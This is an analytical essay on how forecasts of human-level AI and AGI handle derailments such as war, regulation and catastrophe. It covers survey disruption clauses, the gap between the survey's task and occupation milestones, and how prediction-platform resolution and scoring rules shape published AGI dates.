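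Multiplying the 1% technical estimate by the 38% chance of avoiding derailment gives the paper's headline figure of 0.4%. War and regulation account for most of the derailment risk, together lowering that chance to 49%. The other three derailments lower it further, to 38%.

A reader can accept the 38% without accepting the 1%. The constant-hazard version of the 2023 ESPAI forecast gives about a 44% chance of HLMI by 2043. Multiplying this by 38% leaves 17%, so five non-technical risks would cut the forecast probability by more than half. Critics have given several reasons to think this correction is too large.

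### Should these factors be multiplied?

In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build rather than impossible, and that good luck elsewhere could make up for it. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, although the true answer is 1 in 2.

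The reply was that the figures are the chances of avoiding a delay beyond 2043, not of avoiding a war or a pandemic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered only the most severe events and assumed that a good fraction of those wouldn't cause such a delay. This answers the objection that they treated every war as delaying AGI past 2043. But Christiano then pointed out that the 70% for war is just the ratio between a forecast that takes war into account and one that doesn't. On that view, it is an adjustment like any other, and a forecaster who makes it should also adjust for things that could bring AGI sooner.

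Another commenter in the debate proposed three accelerants: an international race, an expensive early AGI that helps make further breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI before 2043 when it would otherwise not have arrived by then, the overall forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. He made up the 5% figures to show how sensitive the forecast was, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such scenarios would make it much higher.

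Accelerants matter so much here because 99% of futures would otherwise miss the deadline, and helping a few of them meet it multiplies the forecast many times over. The same three accelerants raise the ESPAI-based forecast from 17% to about 25%, still well below 44%. Christiano thought that disruptions slow technology down more often than they speed it up.

The steps also affect one another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based much of their war estimate on Taiwan, but one of their technical steps is a massive expansion of chip production. If that succeeds, factories may well be spread across more countries, so a war over Taiwan would do less damage. They accepted this criticism and said they might have been too anchored to today's distribution of production. Regulation raises a similar problem. Strict rules would slow work on algorithms and chips, so futures in which the technical work succeeds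 on time are less likely to have had strict rules.

The commenter's remaining objection was that a derailment would have almost no time to happen if it had to come after the technical steps. If those steps are as hard as the paper estimates, then in the rare futures where they succeed by 2043, they probably succeed only shortly before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders clarified that they meant derailments on the way to AGI, in futures that would otherwise have reached it by 2043.

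After this clarification, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method has two parts: the chance of AGI by 2043 with no derailment, and the chance that nothing derails a future that was on track. A survey with the disruption clause gives roughly the first part, so in principle the second could correct it. But the second part depends on how long before 2043 AGI would otherwise arrive. If AGI is due in 2042, a two-year war would push it past the deadline. If it is due in 2032, it would still arrive just in time after a ten-year interruption, and a war in 2036 would come too late to matter. They acknowledged this, saying that derailments would be much less of a threat if AGI turned out to be easy.

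ESPAI's respondents expect many more early arrivals than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do, so multiplying the ESPAI forecast by 38% lowers it too much. One way to allow for this is to spread the same 62% risk of derailment evenly over the 20 years from 2023 to 2043, which gives a hazard rate of about 4.9% a year. In the constant-hazard model, this lowers the chance of HLMI by 2043 from 44% to 29%, rather than to 17%, because HLMI often arrives before any derailment does. Even this calculation assumes that every derailment is permanent.

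### What the estimates do to a median year

Under the same conversion, the 30% chance of a derailing war is about 1.8% a year, roughly fifteen times the hazard from the tournament's catastrophes. Each row below starts from a median of 24 years without derailments. In the last column, only the first derailment counts, and it causes a ten-year delay.

| Derailments included | Hazard per year | Delay to the median if permanent | Delay to the median if each costs ten years |
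|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes, from the tournament's superforecasters | 0.12% | About half a year | About three months |
| War, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1.8% | About 11 years | About 3.5 years |
| All five derailments, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 4.9% | No median year | About 7.5 years |

Catastrophes alone hardly move the date, while wars, bans and slumps could move it by several years or, if the damage lasts, by decades. The gap between the rows would remain large even if the inputs were quite inaccurate. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders overestimated the yearly risk of a derailing war by a factor of three, the risk would be 0.6%. If the derailment were permanent, that risk would still delay the median by about three years, six times as much as the catastrophes do.

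The "permanent" column is unrealistic for the bottom two rows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risk of missing a deadline, and a project that was only just on schedule could miss it after a short delay. Their figures give no reason to think that a war or a depression would stop AI research forever. The ten-year column is closer to what most people would expect from a severe war, though ten years may be too long for a depression.

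The table also assumes that the risk of derailment doesn't depend on how close HLMI is, which is reasonable for a depression but doubtful for a ban.

### Asking whether before asking when

A survey can also let respondents express their doubts about AGI without listing the causes. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

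LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave 80%. Panelists then estimated the year when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

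Someone who quotes the experts' date as "AGI by 2050" leaves out the first answer. Putting the two together gives a later date:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If arrivals are spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the headline date.

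This is only approximate, because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median expert's overall chance is 28.5%. With other combinations of answers, that median could be above 40%. The two figures can differ only when experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across LEAP's questions. The institute could find the median overall chance by multiplying each panelist's two answers and taking the median of the results.

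LEAP's condition also differs from ESPAI's disruption clause, which excludes futures with a particular kind of event. LEAP's second question excludes every future in which the panel doesn't agree on AGI before 2100, whatever the reason, including technical failure. But it keeps futures in which a war delays AGI from 2045 to 2060, which an ESPAI respondent would probably exclude. The 2050 date therefore already includes temporary derailments, and the 80% reflects permanent ones along with everything else that could prevent AGI this century.

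In its description of the question, the institute doesn't mention catastrophes or tell panelists to assume that science continues. A panelist who fears a nuclear war should therefore lower her first answer if she thinks the damage would last, or give a later year if she thinks the world would recover. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 3.85%. If LEAP's experts agree, catastrophes before mid-century explain at most about four of the 20 percentage points of doubt. Technical failure, long bans and lesser wars would have to explain most of the rest.

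Some of that doubt may be about whether experts will agree that AGI has arrived, rather than whether it will arrive. Panelists predicted what other panelists will agree on, and experts could keep arguing about a definition long after a system meets it. This kind of wording is easy to overlook. After the institute published *Introducing LEAP* (2025), critics noticed that its report presented predictions of what panelists would say in 2030 as plain probabilities, and the institute corrected the text.

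### A date for one war or one pause

None of these forecasts gives a date for AGI under a specific derailment, such as a war over Taiwan. No forecast from 2025 or 2026 seems to do so either, at least not with the same people giving one date with the war and one without. LEAP's eighth wave included a question about what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but a list of obstacles doesn't show how many years each would delay it. For a pause, the nearest thing is the 2040 date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. That date is part of a proposal, so it reflects what the group thinks governments should aim for as well as what it expects a pause to do.

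Separate forecasts for HLMI with and without a war would be more useful than another estimate of how likely a war is. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2045 without a war over Taiwan and a 30% chance with one. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of war, her overall forecast is 46%. Someone who thinks the chance of war is 40% could use her two forecasts to get 42%, without having to guess what she had assumed about Taiwan.

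## Does the clause explain why "all tasks" comes decades before "all occupations"?

ESPAI attaches the disruption clause to HLMI, when machines can do every task, but not to FAOL, when machines could do every occupation. In all four rounds, the forecast without the clause came out more than fifty years later:

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
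| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio (2026) gives those for 2024. (The original 2016 paper put FAOL 122 years away, which would be 2138.)

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every task a surgeon or a lawyer does, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the two questions "logically similar". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats them as two framings of one question, which in principle should get the same answer.

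Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns its questions to random subsets of them. In 2023, 1,714 people counted towards the HLMI forecast and 774 towards the FAOL forecast. But the two survey pages differ in several ways, including the definition, the clause and the preceding questions. Random assignment shows that these differences together affect the forecasts, but not which of them are responsible.

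### What could cause the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. In their preprint, they suggest that FAOL respondents may expect a major disruption, since only the HLMI question includes the clause asking respondents to set one aside. Considering individual occupations before all occupations may also have changed respondents' dates. Based on testing the questions, they thought people might picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or might take "automatable" to mean that employers have adopted the machines. The journal version mentions only the clause, the order of the questions, and the possibility that respondents see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest.

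The clause is an attractive explanation because both forecasts could then be right. A researcher can consistently believe that machines would master every task by 2047 if science continued, and that a war or a ban will probably delay this. If respondents instead read "automatable" as "adopted", they misread the question.

### The derailment risk it would take

The hazard formula can show whether derailments could produce a gap this large. A constant 2.9% yearly chance of HLMI matches the 2023 median. It also gives 11% by 2027, where the survey reported 10%, and reaches 20% in 2031, the same year as the averaged survey curve in Adamczewski's table.

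Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and FAOL respondents differ only in allowing for permanent derailments. These would have to move the median from 24 years to 93, which takes a derailment hazard of about 2.9% a year. That is roughly an even chance of a permanent derailment within 24 years, if HLMI doesn't come first. The other rounds need similarly high rates:

| Survey | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | Years to a 50% chance of FAOL | Derailment hazard needed |
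|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 120 | 1.5% a year |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 1.8% a year |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 2.9% a year |
| 2024 | 18 | 74 | 3.8% a year |

Taken at face value, the table shows researchers' fear of derailment more than doubling in eight years. A pandemic and a war in Europe may have raised it somewhat, but most of the increase comes from the model. The median can be very late only if the curve levels off just above 50%, which happens when derailment is almost as likely each year as HLMI. As HLMI came closer, its yearly chance rose, so the derailment hazard had to rise too. For the same reason, the exact FAOL date has little effect on the derailment hazard. In 2023, a hazard of 2.5% would already have moved the median to 50 years, and less than 0.4 percentage points more would have moved it to 93.

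The required 2.9% is about 24 times the rate implied by the tournament superforecasters' estimates for catastrophes of any kind, so the explanation fails badly on the narrow reading of the clause. It is more plausible on the broad reading, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates convert to 1.8% a year for war alone and 4.9% for all five derailments they consider. But those figures include temporary delays, whereas the required 2.9% counts only permanent derailments.

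ESPAI's respondents don't seem to expect permanent catastrophes on this scale either. Portfolio reports that in 2024 they put the chance that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 18.3% on average. Even if every such disaster happened before HLMI and ended research, other permanent disruptions would have to account for most of the 50% chance needed within 18 years.

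Temporary derailments could explain the gap only if they were extraordinarily long. If one were certain to begin tomorrow, it would have to stop research for 69 years to move the median from 24 years to 93. A series of shorter interruptions would have to halt research for about three-quarters of the time.

### Why the early dates count against it

The possibility of derailment hardly changes the early dates in a forecast. Even a 2.9% yearly risk of permanent derailment delays the date when a forecast reaches 10% by less than three months. According to Grace and colleagues, however, the 2023 forecast already had a ten-year gap at that point, reaching 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL. The first survey had a similar gap, with a 10% chance of HLMI after nine years and of FAOL after twenty.

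Moving the 10% date from 2027 to 2037 would require a derailment hazard of about 25% a year. At that rate, HLMI would have only about a 10% chance of ever arriving, and the FAOL forecast would have no median year. No constant hazard can fit both the 10% and 50% dates.

The answers people typed in are even harder to reconcile with derailments. Adamczewski lists them as they stood before any curve fitting. These are the medians from 2023, with the first three rows from people who named years and the last two from people who named probabilities:

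| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The wait for a 10% chance is eight times as long for FAOL as for HLMI, while the wait for a 90% chance is only twice as long. A risk of permanent derailment would have the opposite effect, leaving the 5-year wait for a 10% chance of HLMI almost unchanged and turning the 50-year wait for a 90% chance into "never". Nor can that risk explain the 0% answer. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within ten years if science continues would still give it more than zero after allowing for derailments, unless she is certain that one is coming.

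These medians come from two different groups, so they don't show how any one person would change her answer. But the groups were chosen at random, and the differences are far too large for a small bias in either group to matter.

### Could the explanation survive?

The 2.9% calculation assumes that derailments are equally likely whether HLMI is close or far away. If bans become more likely as HLMI approaches, a lower overall risk could produce the late FAOL median. Adamczewski's rerun of the original analysis gives a 50% chance of FAOL by 2110, slightly earlier than the published date, and an 80% chance of HLMI by the same year. If derailments cause the whole 30-point difference, the chance of one by 2110 must be at least 30%. Peterson's bounds guarantee this minimum regardless of how the risks are related. A 30% chance over 87 years is much more plausible than a 50% chance within 24 years.

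The explanation still has a problem at early dates. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the average chance within ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. For the clause to explain this gap, disruptions would have to prevent HLMI in about two-thirds of the futures in which it would otherwise arrive within a decade. A respondent who expected governments to ban nearly every fast-moving AI programme could believe this, but it seems unlikely that enough researchers held that view in 2023 to produce these averages.

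Differences of opinion among respondents could also contribute to the gap. Adamczewski found that FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 split into clusters near 0% and 100%, while HLMI forecasts did not. A minority may expect civilisation to collapse, but the same pattern would appear if two groups read the question differently. The gamma curves probably exaggerate the split, since they can rise from near zero to near certainty faster than a respondent intended.

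The clause could still plausibly account for some of the 69-year gap, from half a year to seven or eight years on the previous section's estimates, but most of the gap probably has another cause.

### Occupations, hands and hiring

Before respondents reach the FAOL question, they have estimated a date for one of the last occupations to be automated. Someone who has just put novelists or judges in 2110 can hardly put all occupations in 2050. HLMI respondents aren't asked for such an estimate first, and may be thinking of an ordinary task when they answer about every task. This difference could delay both the early and the late FAOL dates, and an explanation of the FAOL answers has to account for both.

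The physical-work explanation looks weaker. Someone who puts FAOL late because robots are clumsy should name plumbers or roofers as the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues report that the largest category of answers in 2023 was instead computer and mathematical occupations, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare, which does involve physical work, with 56. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years.

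That wiring question had no disruption clause, and neither did the questions about other single tasks. The latest 50% date among them was 27 years away, for solving famous open problems in mathematics. Leaving out the clause evidently isn't enough to push a forecast into the next century, although disruptions would affect such near dates less than a distant one.

In the 2016 survey, much of the gap already appears in the forecasts for AI researcher, a single occupation that needs little physical skill. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* puts the median estimate for automating that job at 80 years among respondents educated in Europe, 109 among those educated in Asia and 124 among those educated in North America. The whole sample expected HLMI in 45 years. The answers aren't entirely coherent, though, since the Asian group's estimate for all occupations was 104 years, five years sooner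 than its estimate for AI researchers alone.

The word "occupation" may explain the gap. The FAOL page in the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire defines the milestone by what machines could be built to do, but then asks how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen", which sounds like an event in the job market. A respondent who read it that way would add time for employers to buy the machines and for governments to allow them, despite the reminder to think about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake, although writing it presumably allowed more than a few minutes to think about the definition.

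A long wait for adoption would also fit the raw answers fairly well, since the median FAOL dates are 35 to 50 years later than the HLMI dates at all three probabilities. But a respondent who thought whole jobs were harder than separate tasks could give the same dates. The FAOL page includes an optional box for comments on how people interpreted the question, so AI Impacts could learn more by counting how many of the comments it already has mention hiring, regulation or war. This would take little work, although people who leave comments may not be typical.

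This uncertainty complicates getting a single date from the survey. Adamczewski pools HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and gets a 50% date of 2073. That is sensible if the two questions differ only in framing. If the clause affects the answers, the pooled date combines forecasts that set derailments aside with forecasts that may allow for them, so it is unclear what the date is conditional on.

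### The experiment that would settle it

In ESPAI, everyone asked about HLMI saw the clause and nobody asked about FAOL did, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of the other differences between the two questions. To isolate it, a survey could randomly assign respondents to the HLMI question with or without the clause, keeping the definition, answer format and preceding questions identical.

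The 2023 sample would have been large enough to detect a sizeable effect from removing the clause. With the clause, the average chance of HLMI within 40 years was 55%. Under the constant-hazard model, removing it would lower this to about 35% if respondents expected a 2.9% yearly risk of permanent derailment, and to 46% if they expected 1%. Splitting the people who named probabilities into two groups would leave roughly 430 in each, and chance alone would often produce a difference of two or three points. The tournament's catastrophe rate would lower the average by only about one point, which the experiment would probably not detect.

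Two more groups could answer the FAOL question, one with the clause added and one without. If disruption explains the gap, adding the clause should move the FAOL date most of the way to the HLMI date. Another group could answer the FAOL question without first considering single occupations, which would test whether question order affects the answer. The main drawback is that each version would have fewer respondents.

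A null result could mean either that the clause removes nothing important or that it repeats what respondents already assume. Respondents who never see the clause may still picture science carrying on as usual, because few people think about wars when answering questions about machines. Both groups would then give the same date even if they thought a disruption was quite likely. Asking respondents afterwards whether they had allowed for disruptions, and how likely they thought one was, would help distinguish the two explanations.

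## What happens to an AGI question if a catastrophe comes first?

A platform's resolution rules can make an AGI forecast conditional on no major disruption, as the disruption clause does in a survey. Suppose a question is about whether AGI will arrive by 2050, and a nuclear war in 2035 destroys the AI laboratories and chip factories. The platform could wait until 2050 and resolve the question as "no", or it could annul it. If the question is about when AGI will arrive, the platform could resolve it as later than the last available date. The question's writer may also not have considered a war, in which case the platform's staff have to decide what to do.

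### Called-off bets

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined conditional probability through bets that both sides call off if a condition fails. For example, you might bet on a horse with a bookmaker who agrees to return your stake if it rains. If a winning bet pays $1, the price in dollars at which you would be equally happy to buy or sell the bet is your probability that the horse wins, given no rain.

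The same bet works for AGI. In the invented world of 100 equally likely futures, AGI comes first in 45, a derailment comes first in 15, and neither happens by 2050 in the other 40. A ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050, and the seller refunds the price if a derailment comes first. At a price of p dollars, the buyer gains 1 − p in 45 futures, loses p in 40, and gets her money back in 15. The bet is fair when her gains and losses balance:

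45(1 − p) = 40p

This gives p = 45/85, or about 53 cents, the same as the probability of AGI given that no derailment came first.

De Finetti's argument also shows why a forecaster shouldn't sell the called-off ticket at the unconditional price of 45 cents. By her own probabilities, she should also be willing to pay 45 cents for an ordinary ticket that pays $1 if AGI comes first, and nearly 7 cents for one that pays 45 cents if a derailment comes first. A trader could buy the called-off ticket from her and sell her the other two. The payouts would cancel out whatever happened, leaving him with a profit of nearly 7 cents.

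Annulment makes the forecast a called-off bet, scored in points instead of money, so the forecaster does best by entering 53%. But the incentive is weak. On a logarithmic scale where 50% earns nothing and certainty in the right answer earns 100 points, entering 45% because she overlooked the annulment rule would lower her score by only about one and a half points on average.

If all 15 derailments are catastrophes, the possible rules give these results:

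| Rule | Futures that count | Futures with AGI among them | Best entry for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve as "no" at the deadline | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Annul if a catastrophe comes before AGI | 85 | 45 | 53% |
| Annul after any catastrophe before the deadline | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Place the outcome beyond the last date | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The 50% figure also assumes that a catastrophe follows AGI before 2050 in 5 of the 45 futures with AGI. Annulling the question after any catastrophe removes those 5 futures as well as the 15 in which a catastrophe came first. Even when AGI comes first, the platform might not resolve the question before the catastrophe, because people may need months to agree that a system qualifies.

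On a question about dates, derailed futures fall after the last date, along with futures in which the technology takes too long. The forecast for 2050 is 45%, as it would be under the "no" rule. The advantage is that readers can see how much probability lies beyond the range, though not how much of it comes from derailments.

If the question has no rule for a catastrophe, the forecaster has to guess what the staff would do. If she thinks they are as likely to annul the question as to resolve it as "no", she should count each derailed future as half a future, which gives 45/92.5, or about 49%. Two people with identical beliefs about AGI and war could therefore enter numbers eight points apart because they disagree about what the staff would do.

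### Two questions that stay open until about 2200

Metaculus has had two popular AGI questions open since 2020. The easier one, number 3479, was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, but Metaculus now calls the system it describes "weakly general AI". The question requires a single system to pass a modest Turing test and a test of common-sense reading, do as well as a good student on the maths section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

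Question 5121 is about "general AI" and sets a higher bar. The system must survive a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems of the kind that companies use in job interviews. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces these criteria for a market that is meant to resolve in the same way. (Manifold is a prediction market where people trade mainly with play money.)

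Neither the original text of 3479 nor the criteria that Manifold copied from 5121 mention war, extinction or any other catastrophe. Both do provide for disputes about whether a system qualifies. For 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the question's author and two AI experts of his choice would vote. That is sensible for the next few years, but the question doesn't close until 1 January 2200, and all three will probably have died by then.

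Question 5121 closes on 24 December 2199, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Without a special rule for catastrophes, the simplest reading is that one would leave both questions open. If a war in 2035 set civilisation back and researchers eventually built AGI in 2110, the answer would be 2110. If AGI still didn't exist at the end of 2199, the outcome would lie beyond the range. Metaculus has handled an ordinary delay this way. When SpaceX hadn't launched its Super Heavy booster by 29 March 2022, the last date in the question's range, Metaculus resolved the launch question as later than that date.

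On this reading, the Metaculus dates are unconditional forecasts. A forecaster should treat a ten-year ban as a possible ten-year delay and assign the probability of permanent derailment to dates after 2199. She should also account for events that could speed up AGI, including any that a war might cause. But the question uses the date when the system is first publicly described, so if a government at war built AGI in secret, the answer would be the year it told the public.

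Metaculus could still add a catastrophe rule to 5121, and it has already changed one of the question's criteria. The version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, recorded in March 2026, requires an average of 90% on the exam questions, while Manifold's copy also requires at least 75% in every subject. However, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* discourage changes after a question opens because they can affect existing forecasts. A rule that annulled 5121 after a catastrophe would turn about 1,900 people's unconditional forecasts into conditional ones unless they revised them.

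The community's median dates have moved a good deal in less than two years:

| When | Weakly general AI (3479) | General AI (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed an interquartile range of March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI and 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI. The lower end of the second range had passed a month earlier, so the community saw about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already been announced, even though the question was still open. A catastrophe in November could therefore have come after weakly general AI but before anyone had resolved the question. Under the question's text, the earlier date would still be the correct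 answer, but recording it would require a survivor to resolve the question.

Manifold's copy of question 5121 showed a later date, 2036.4, but this is an expected value rather than a median. If traders put 5% on 2100 to cover catastrophes and very slow progress, and the rest of their probability averaged 2033, that 5% would raise the expected value by more than three years, to about 2036.4, but would shift a median much less.

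### Annulled, ambiguous or N/A

Metaculus also has general rules for questions it can't resolve normally. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are too uncertain, for example because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but "a key assumption of the question was overturned". Until April 2023, "ambiguous" covered both situations. Metaculus scores nobody on either kind of question, and says that neither kind counts in competitions.

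An AGI question may assume, without saying so, that civilisation survives. The platform accepts that many assumptions are unstated, such as that an organisation will continue to publish its data. The criteria for questions 3479 and 5121 refer to press releases, talks and expert votes, all of which need a functioning society. After a nuclear war, staff could reasonably conclude that the question no longer made sense.

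But Metaculus also promises to follow the written criteria whenever possible, and here it would be. Its guidelines recommend Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which is whether someone who could see the future could tell you if the event had happened. A clairvoyant looking at the world in 2050, after a catastrophe, could easily see that nobody had built AGI. The case for leaving the question open is therefore stronger than the case for annulling it. It is stronger still for a ban or a regional war, because a law against building AGI doesn't make it unclear whether anyone has built it.

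The guidelines also ask authors to consider edge cases and "unknown unknowns", so a sentence about catastrophe would have fit them, even one that only confirmed that the question stays open.

Manifold's equivalent of annulment is to resolve a market as "N/A", which, according to its *market details*, reverses every transaction, including profits from selling shares. Suppose a trader bought "yes" shares in an AGI market at 30 cents and sold them at 60. She would lose her profit if a war years later led the creator to resolve the market as N/A. Her trade therefore pays off only if there is no derailment.

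This is one reason Manifold users can object to an N/A resolution. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* makes an exception for markets whose criteria provide for an N/A resolution in advance. Its example is a market on whether Biden will beat Trump that resolves as N/A if either man dies before the election. This is de Finetti's bet, and an AGI market could use the same wording with a nuclear war in place of a candidate's death.

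Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve "no" if the milestone in question 3479 hadn't been reached by the deadline. It had no exception for catastrophes, so it would have resolved "no" if a war had stopped AI research first.

Another Manifold market was about the exact year AGI would arrive. Its creator wrote a detailed FAQ and asked people not to trade until it was clear enough. The FAQ covered systems that are slower or more expensive than a human, and systems a company keeps to itself, but not catastrophes. In a market like this, the probabilities for all the options have to add up to 100%, so if there is no option for "later" or "never", the forecast is conditional on AGI arriving in one of the listed years, even without an N/A rule.

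Metaculus's conditional pairs are a more transparent alternative. Each pair links two yes/no questions, and forecasters predict the answer to the second question twice, once for each possible answer to the first. Metaculus scores the forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other. Question 5121 can't be part of a pair because it isn't a yes/no question, but a question about whether AGI will arrive by 2050 could.

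In the 100 futures, a catastrophe happens before 2050 in 20, and AGI also arrives in 5 of those. The chance of AGI is therefore 25% if there is a catastrophe. In the other 80 futures AGI arrives in 40, so the chance is 50% if there isn't. Weighting the two by how likely each case is gives the unconditional forecast:

0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 45%

Readers could apply their own weights to the forecasts, as with separate forecasts for a war over Taiwan. The weakness is that Metaculus could score the 25% forecast only after a catastrophe.

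### Points in a ruined world

Even a clear rule may have little influence on forecasters who don't expect to be around when it applies. A forecaster who dies in a nuclear war gains nothing from a good score, and one who survives probably won't care much about her Metaculus ranking or Manifold balance. A selfish forecaster can therefore ignore such futures even if the platform would count them.

Suppose that an ordinary point is worth 1 to her, that a point in a derailed future is worth w, and that the platform resolves the question as "no" after a derailment. Her best entry is:

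q = 45 / (45 + 40 + 15w)

If she cares equally about points in every future, w is 1 and she enters 45%. If she doesn't care about points in a ruined world, w is 0 and she enters 53%, the same forecast she would enter if the platform had promised to annul the question.

But a selfish forecaster would also ignore futures in which AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe before anyone awards the points. That pulls her forecast in the other direction. If every catastrophe makes points worthless, her best entry depends on how many of the 45 futures with AGI end badly:

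| Futures with AGI that end in ruin before scoring | Futures she still cares about | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 53% |
| 5 | 80 | 50% |
| 12 | 73 | 45% |
| 20 | 65 | 38% |

In the last row, AGI arrives in 25 of the 65 futures she cares about, so she does best by entering 38%, even though she believes there is a 45% chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who expects AGI to be deadly has an incentive to predict that it will come late, because an early date would prove correct only in futures where she can't benefit from being right. This incentive problem could make a published AGI date earlier or later than forecasters believe, depending on whether they worry more about disasters before AGI or disasters caused by it.

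This only applies to disasters severe enough to make points worthless. After a ten-year ban on large training runs, a depression, or a war on another continent, Metaculus would still be running and its users would still care about their scores. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a much higher risk of derailment from events like these than the tournament's superforecasters estimate from catastrophes. The platforms' written rule should therefore work as intended for most derailments.

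Questions about extinction are the worst case. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) can resolve as "yes" only if nobody is left to score, so a forecaster who cares only about points should enter the lowest probability the page accepts. Metaculus warns writers about questions where only one answer could realistically be the official result, because they reward forecasters for entering something other than their real beliefs. The warning wasn't written with extinction in mind, but it applies to this question.

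### Rewarding people in time

One way around the problem is to reward forecasters before the outcome is known. In an ordinary market, traders can get this reward by selling early. Someone who expects the risk of war to rise can bet against AGI now, then sell at a profit once others become worried, while she can still spend the money. This works if the question would resolve "no" after a war and the platform doesn't reverse her trades.

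A trader who plans to sell before the war needs a buyer, but that buyer will also want to sell before the war, as will the next one. If everyone knows that a correct bet pays nothing worth having in a ruined world, the price may never reflect the risk. Traders can make money from war risk only if others take it into account, either because they are honest or because they expect someone else to.

A loan avoids this because the person who fears ruin gets the money while he can still use it. Someone who thinks ruin is unlikely lends him $100 today, and he repays a larger sum in 2050 if civilisation is still intact. For a 15% chance of ruin, the fair repayment is about $118, before interest. But an extra $18 over 24 years is only about 0.7% a year, so even a small disagreement about inflation, or about whether he would repay, could outweigh the disagreement about ruin.

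Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without using the event's outcome. An organiser splits forecasters into groups and rewards each person for predicting another group's median answer, so she can pay everyone next week, even for forecasts about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach for the distant dates in its tournament.

The idea is that people who see the same evidence and think carefully should reach similar conclusions. If a forecaster trusts the other group to do this, her own best estimate is also a good guess at theirs, so she has no reason to ignore futures in which everyone is dead.

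Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answer, gives them a reason to conform. Suppose a forecaster believes the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 45% but expects the other group to forget about derailments and answer 53%. She would then expect to score better by entering 53%. The other group may be making the same calculation about her group. Both groups could settle on 53% even if every member privately believed 45%, and their agreement would look like good evidence. An organiser could reduce this risk by stating the catastrophe rule prominently, so that people expect each other to follow it. The method also discourages forecasters from using information that the other group doesn't have.

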